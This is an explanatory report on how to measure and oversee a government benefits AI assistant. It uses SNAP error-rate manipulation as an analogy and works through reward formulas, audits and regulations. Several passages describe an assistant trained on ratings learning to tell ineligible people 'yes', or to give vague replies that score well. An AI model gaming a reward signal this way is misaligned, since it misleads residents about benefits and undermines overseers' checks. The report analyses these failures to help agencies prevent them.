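The federal government used to pay bonuses to states with the lowest or most improved error rates. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million*, Virginia's agency hired a consultant in 2010 who trained its reviewers to "use whatever means necessary" to find a decision correct. If they couldn't, they were to find a reason to drop the case from the sample. The reviewers objected that this was dishonest, and the agency admitted that a manager had pressured and intimidated them into doing it. The agency used the method until 2015 and received unearned bonuses for three years.

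Other states used the same consultant. The U.S. Department of Justice announced settlements of nearly $7 million with Wisconsin and more than $3.9 million with Louisiana. Mississippi had to repay $5 million, and six other states had repaid a total of $41 million, according to the Northside Sun. The consultant agreed to pay $751,571 to settle False Claims Act liability (U.S. Department of Justice, *Consultant Agrees to Pay $751,571 to Settle False Claims Act Liability*). The Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency responsible for SNAP, suspended its annual error-rate reporting after identifying concerns in 2014.

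Altering a few reviews can greatly change the error rate. Suppose 1,000 sampled households receive equal benefits and 100 of them aren't eligible for any, so the error rate is 10%. If reviewers drop 30 of those 100 cases and mark another 30 as correct, 40 errors remain among 970 cases, and the rate falls to 4.1%.

This change would now be worth far more than the old bonuses. ABC News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026) reports that from October 2027, states with error rates of 6% or more could have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of SNAP benefits. Missouri, with a rate of 8.7% and about $1.5 billion in benefits, could owe $150 million a year. Cutting the reported rate from 10% to 4.1% would eventually save a state of that size $225 million a year.

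Under the rules, states with error rates of 13.34% or above get at least a year's delay before they have to pay, so a state just below that level could save money by making more mistakes.

Chance also affects the rates, because they come from samples. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, found that states' bills will vary considerably from year to year through chance alone. If Missouri's true rate were exactly 8%, ordinary sampling error could determine whether it owed $75 million or $150 million.

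A state can also lower its payment error rate honestly without helping residents. Corinth (2026) shows in *Paying for Payment Errors* that enrolling a household lowers the rate only if the household's expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the state's current rate. Suppose a state pays a total of $3,000 to ten households and makes $300 of errors, a rate of 10%. Adding a household with a $300 benefit and an expected error of $15 lowers the rate to 9.5%. If the expected error is $60, perhaps because the family's wages change every week, the rate rises to 10.9%. Both households may be entitled to the money, but a state that judged its assistant by the payment error rate would have a reason to prefer that only the first one applied.

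Small overpayments to eligible households lower the rate more than exact payments do. The formula ignores errors of up to $58 a month for these households, so a household that is due $300 and receives $358 counts as correct. The extra $58 still increases the total benefits in the denominator, which lowers the rate.

Overpayments made up about seven eighths of SNAP's national error rate in the 2025 fiscal year (9.28% of benefits, against 1.33% for underpayments), according to CBPP's *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families and State Budgets*. The advocacy group FRAC (2026) points out that a state that denied every application would score zero, because the rate leaves out people who receive nothing.

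A separate federal measure, the case and procedural error rate, covers wrongful denials and terminations, and it was 43.81% nationally in the 2024 fiscal year. It also covers procedural mistakes, so it probably overstates how many eligible people were denied or cut off. But it counts applicants as properly denied if they missed an interview because they couldn't reach a caseworker. Since Congress ended the bonuses in 2018, states have had no financial reward for keeping this rate low.

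It is less clear how much the new charges have changed states' behavior. The number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026, but Corinth found no link between the strength of a state's incentive to cut errors and how much its caseload fell. Other parts of the same law, including wider work requirements, may explain much of the decline. But nearly every state was under some pressure to cut errors, so comparing states can't rule out a nationwide effect from the charges.

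An agency that paid its vendor for good audit results would create a similar temptation. The Department of Agriculture re-checks part of each state's sample and adjusts the rate if the results disagree. Auditors of an assistant would need a similar outside check and a record of every conversation they dropped and why.

### The measures compared

Audits and test questions are the most useful measures for decisions such as whether to release a new version, because they check correctness directly and take days instead of months. Only later records show whether anyone acted on the advice. The table includes immediate ratings for comparison.

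| Measure | Captures correctness? | Delay | Misses | Easiest way to game it | Personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | Only errors residents notice | Seconds | People who don't rate | Tell people what they hope to hear | Little |
| Audited answers | Yes, given the facts the resident supplied | Days or weeks | Facts nobody mentioned | Drop or excuse bad cases | Conversation logs |
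| Test questions | Yes | Hours or days | Questions nobody wrote | Tune the assistant to known questions | None |
| Later records | Only if someone re-checks the decision | Months or years | People who never applied | Advise only near-certain cases to apply | Conversations linked to claims |
| Real hindsight rating | Partly | Weeks or months | People who don't reply or never learn of the error | Discourage uncertain claims | Contact details |
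| Simulated hindsight rating | As well as the simulation does | Hours or days | Consequences nobody simulated | Exploit flaws in the simulation | None if the cases are fictional |
| Surrogate index | Only if early signs predict it | Weeks | Harm with no early sign | Inflate the early signs | Past claims and early actions |

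## What can ratings still be used for?

An auditor who knows the benefit rules can confirm that an answer is correct but can't easily judge whether a resident could follow it, because the auditor already understands the official terms and knows which form the answer refers to. They could approve a correct deadline even if half the readers misunderstood the sentence. Residents know whether they understood the reply, whether it felt respectful, whether the link worked on their phone, and whether the Spanish read naturally.

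There is also a democratic case for ratings. Residents pay for public services and often have no alternative to them, so they should have a say in how those services treat them. If an agency stopped collecting ratings, its staff, its vendor and a panel of experts would decide among themselves what good service means.

Gordon (2026), in *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust*, argues that local governments routinely collect residents' views and then do little with them, and that a chatbot that only gives out information could make this worse. He describes how Evanston, Illinois, invited residents to examine health data from 2022 and add local knowledge before the city published it. The data put life expectancy in one mostly Black neighborhood 16 years below the city's average. Gordon credits the invitation with making people willing to work with the city. He has designed public consultations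 for nearly two decades, and he doesn't compare Evanston with cities that skipped this step. Still, a thumbs-down doesn't let residents question data or explain what is missing from it, as they could in Evanston.

The democratic argument is stronger for how an agency treats people than for what it tells them about eligibility. Legislators, who also answer to voters, decide who qualifies for a benefit. A resident who dislikes a correct "no" can campaign for a different rule. Training the assistant to say "yes" doesn't change the rule, so the agency will still refuse the claim. Other people affected by an answer may be unable to rate it, like the tenants whose landlords asked New York's chatbot about housing vouchers.

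An agency therefore needs a way to use ratings to learn about clarity and treatment without letting residents' hopes influence the verdict. Four ways of doing this can be tested on the eligibility example, where a "yes" got a good rating 90% of the time and a "no" 35%. When ratings made up half the total weight, the assistant said yes to anyone with more than a 22.5% chance of qualifying, instead of more than 50%.

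### Use low ratings to choose conversations for review

The most cautious option is to keep ratings out of the reward and use bad ones only to decide which conversations experts read. The experts judge each answer by the rules, so the threshold stays at 1/2.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 rated answers are wrong. Residents notice 100 of these mistakes and rate them badly. They also give bad ratings to 10% of the other 9,900 answers for unrelated reasons, such as a slow reply. Reviewers who check every badly rated answer will read 1,090, of which 190 (17%) are wrong. In a random sample, about 10% would be wrong, so the ratings save reviewers some time, but they never see the other 810 mistakes.

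The mistakes that staff do see are also unrepresentative. With the Scottish ratings, 65 of every 100 false noes would get a bad rating, compared with 10 of every 100 false yeses. Staff who corrected the mistakes they saw would therefore fix many false noes but few false yeses. If they did this by telling the assistant to be less strict, they would push it toward yes even though the ratings were never used in the reward. The agency should therefore also give staff some well-rated and unrated conversations to review, and calculate its error rates only from a random sample of all conversations.

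### Compare each rating with others for the same verdict

An agency that does want to train on ratings could subtract the average rating for the same verdict:

reward = w × correctness + (1 − w) × (rating − average rating for that verdict)

A good rating counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, so before weighting, a good rating adds 0.65 to a "no" but only 0.10 to a "yes", while a bad rating subtracts 0.35 from a "no" and 0.90 from a "yes". The adjustment averages zero for both verdicts, so only correctness affects which one scores higher on average, and the threshold returns to 1/2. The assistant can still score higher by explaining a refusal well.

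This works fully only if the favorability gap is the same for everyone. If the average gap is 55 points but people with borderline cases have a gap of 65, then 10 points of pull remain for them. With w = 0.5, their threshold is 0.45.

Vague answers cause a bigger problem. Software has to sort the answers by verdict first, and some will be neither a yes nor a no. Suppose these go into a third category with an average rating of 0.60, and "you may well be able to get support" gets a good rating 85% of the time. If graders give that reply half a mark for correctness, it scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.60) = 0.375, whoever is asking. A yes scores 0.5 × q and a no scores 0.5 × (1 − q), where q is the person's chance of qualifying. The vague reply therefore scores highest for everyone with a chance between 25% and 75%, the people who most need a careful answer.

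As vague replies became more common, the category's average would rise toward 0.85 and the advantage of vague replies would shrink. But the category would also contain honest partial answers, which the Government Digital Service has GOV.UK Chat give on purpose because it considers them better than misleading information. If residents gave these answers a good rating half the time, they would score 0.10 below an average of 0.60 and 0.35 below an average of 0.85, so training would discourage them more and more. Separate categories for partial answers and clarifying questions would help. Even then, training would tend to produce wording that the sorting software misclassifies, such as a "no" that sounds like a "yes".

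### Count ratings only when the answer is correct

Another option is to give a wrong answer nothing, however much the resident liked it. A correct answer earns 1 + b × rating, where b is the weight on ratings. With the Scottish ratings, the average rewards are:

yes: q × (1 + 0.90b)

no: (1 − q) × (1 + 0.35b)

The assistant earns more by saying yes when:

q > (1 + 0.35b) ÷ (2 + 1.25b)

If the facts settle the case, q is 0 or 1 and the correct answer always scores higher. If they don't, a slight bias toward yes remains. With b = 1, the threshold is 0.42, so the assistant says yes to someone with a 45% chance of qualifying, because yes scores about 0.86 on average and no scores 0.74. With b = 0.2, the threshold is 0.48 and the assistant tells the same person no. The threshold can't fall below 0.28 however large b becomes, whereas adding ratings to correctness could lead the assistant to say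 yes to everyone.

These results assume that whoever checks the answers makes no mistakes. The table also gives thresholds for a checker that passes 85% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, like the automated judge in the earlier audit example.

| Weight on ratings (b) | Threshold with a perfect checker | Threshold with the unreliable checker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
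| 1 | 0.42 | 0.26 |

The unreliable checker does so much damage because each false yes it passes usually gets a good rating too. An agency with only an automated judge should therefore keep b low, or combine this method with the previous one. If a passed answer earns 1 + b × (rating − average rating for passed answers with that verdict), the threshold is 1/2 again, even with the unreliable checker. The problem with vague answers would remain, and the agency would still have to check every rated answer before its rating could count.

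### Ask about clarity and outcome separately

An agency could instead ask two questions, such as "Was this answer easy to understand?" and "Was this the answer you hoped for?", and train only on replies to the first. It could also use the second to identify people who had hoped for a no, whom it would misclassify if it compared ratings by verdict.

Most standard survey questions don't make this separation. According to *Requirements for transforming federal customer experience and service delivery*, American agencies ask not only about trust but also what made the difference or could have been better, and whether there is anything else to add. GovStack's *Satisfaction*, part of a set of specifications for digital government, suggests asking whether people accomplished what they intended to do. Someone who tried to claim a benefit and was correctly told they didn't qualify might well answer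 no. The open-ended questions are more useful here, because a resident can write that a page was out of date or that a word made no sense.

The outcome may affect both replies. In the Scottish survey, the gap was larger on understanding the decision (64 points) than on fair treatment (55). If a clarity question had a 64-point gap and carried half the weight in the reward, the threshold would fall to 0.18, slightly worse than with the general rating. An agency therefore shouldn't assume that a question measures clarity just because it contains the word "understand".

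A team could check clarity ratings by comparing them only among people who gave the same reply about the outcome. A better check is to test understanding directly. *Measuring success*, British government guidance, describes "usability benchmarking", in which researchers watch people attempt a set of tasks and record whether they succeed. For an assistant, researchers could ask participants what they would do next, by what date, and why they do or don't qualify. A participant who can explain the reason for a refusal has understood it, even if the refusal annoys them. This kind of testing is too slow to produce a reward for training, but a team could use it to find out which of two explanations works better.

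### Checks before a new version goes live

Each of these methods depends on assumptions that could fail, so an agency also needs evidence from outside the ratings before it releases a new version.

An agency should start with an audit set, which is a set of questions with known answers that nobody uses for training. American agencies already have to do something similar. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) requires them to use their own data for independent evaluations of AI they buy. It says the vendor shouldn't have access to this data, which should resemble real use as closely as possible. Contracts must also let agencies evaluate systems regularly, for instance every quarter.

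The agency should report false noes and false yeses separately, because ratings are likely to shift errors from the first kind to the second, and overall accuracy can hide that shift. Suppose an audit set has 500 people who qualify and 500 who don't. The old version gives 50 false noes and 50 false yeses, and the new one gives 20 false noes and 80 false yeses. Both are 90% accurate, but the share of ineligible people who get a false yes has risen from 10% to 16%. Whether the new version is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

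The agency should also report audit results by group, including by language and type of benefit. If 5% of questions are in Spanish, a random sample of 1,000 includes only about 50 of them. With an error rate of 10%, the margin of error for Spanish speakers would be about 8 percentage points, too wide to detect anything but a very large problem. The agency would have to add Spanish questions to the audit beyond those in the random sample.

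The next step is a stop rule that blocks a release if accuracy falls, even if ratings rise. Staff should write it before they see any results, because in 2025 OpenAI's managers had warnings from expert testers and still let users' approval decide. The rule should cover edits to the system prompt as well as retraining. If ratings rise while accuracy falls, staff should also check whether the assistant is answering yes to a larger share of questions. Software can easily count this every day, although a change in what people ask could also explain an increase.

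A rule that blocks a release only when the fall in accuracy is statistically significant will let bad versions through if the audit is small. With 385 audited answers from each version, a fall from 90% to 87% would be significant at the usual 5% level only about a quarter of the time. A safer rule would require the team to show that accuracy hasn't fallen by more than a set amount. If accuracy hasn't changed, an agency needs about 2,800 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of 2 points, or fewer if both versions answer the same questions.

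Contracts need similar protection. Suppose a vendor earns £10,000 for each point that satisfaction rises and loses £10,000 for each point that accuracy falls. In the earlier example of 1,000 residents with a 30% chance of qualifying, telling everyone yes raised good ratings by 55 points and cut accuracy by 40, so the vendor would gain £150,000. A contract that paid the satisfaction bonus only if both error rates stayed under agreed limits would pay no bonus in this case.

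OMB doesn't ban paying vendors for high satisfaction ratings, but it tells agencies to consider carefully whether the measures behind any incentive are correctly tied to the results they want. It also encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor restore the old version if the new one fails to meet them.

### What American, British and EU rules require

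The strictest American requirements apply to "high-impact" AI. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) defines this as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect, for example, someone's access to government services. Agencies must test such systems before use and monitor them afterwards. They must also complete an impact assessment and have it reviewed by someone in the agency who didn't work on the system. Where appropriate, they must let users and the public give feedback and use that feedback in their decisions. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

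An assistant that only gives information may not count as high-impact. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses refers to AI behind an agency's decision or action, and if a resident gives up after the assistant wrongly says no, the decision to give up is the resident's own. But the list also includes the ability to apply for critical federal benefits, so the high-impact label would be much harder to avoid with the applications planned for America.gov.

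Agencies also have to reassess a high-impact system after a significant modification, including an update that makes earlier evaluations misleading. Retraining on ratings would probably qualify if it changed how often the assistant answered yes, but much depends on how each agency reads these rules. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the current approach gives agencies more discretion than the previous administration's did, which makes consistent implementation harder.

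Another set of rules covers any language model that a federal agency buys, except for national security systems. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) is mainly about political bias, but it also requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. A flat "yes" to someone with a 25% chance of qualifying would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. Agencies must ask vendors for a way to report answers that break these principles, which resembles using complaints to choose conversations for review. Agencies may also ask how a vendor trained its model after the initial stage, and so could find out whether the training used thumbs-up ratings. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

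None of these memos prohibits an agency from training an assistant on residents' ratings. OMB's procurement rules do require contracts to bar vendors from using an agency's non-public data to train commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. This presumably covers conversations and ratings, but a vendor could still use them to train a model for that agency alone.

The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* title calls for government-wide standards on how agencies "solicit and consider" voluntary feedback. OMB also required its designated high-impact service providers to submit improvement plans in September 2026, including budget requests tied to customer experience. Managers therefore have a reason to care about the scores even if no model is trained on them.

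In Britain, *Measuring user satisfaction* tells government teams that they must let people give feedback at the end of an online service and must publish satisfaction data at least once a month. For Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who look after someone, it suggests emailing claimants for feedback once they get a decision, because their experience may not end with the form. It also advises teams to seek feedback from people who drop out and to measure the satisfaction of those who need help by phone or in person.

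The guidance then describes a cycle of finding patterns in the satisfaction data, choosing what to change, testing the change on users, and checking whether satisfaction changes as expected. This is sensible advice for a web form, but a team working on an assistant could follow every step and still make its answers less accurate, because no step involves checking them against the rules. The Government Digital Service's own tests of GOV.UK Chat go much further.

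The EU has postponed its main requirements. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk, and requires developers to test them against measures chosen in advance. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the obligations for this category now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. They apply to systems already on the market by then only if someone substantially modifies them later, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* says the main reason for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready.

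The Act applies to any provider that sells into the EU, including American vendors, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline* (2026) confirms. It is less clear whether an assistant that tells someone they probably qualify is evaluating their eligibility or only explaining the rules. Either way, people must be told that they are dealing with an AI system. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the delay doesn't apply to this duty.

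The 2024 text also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. An assistant that learned from ratings of its own overoptimistic answers could fall under this requirement if it counted as high-risk.
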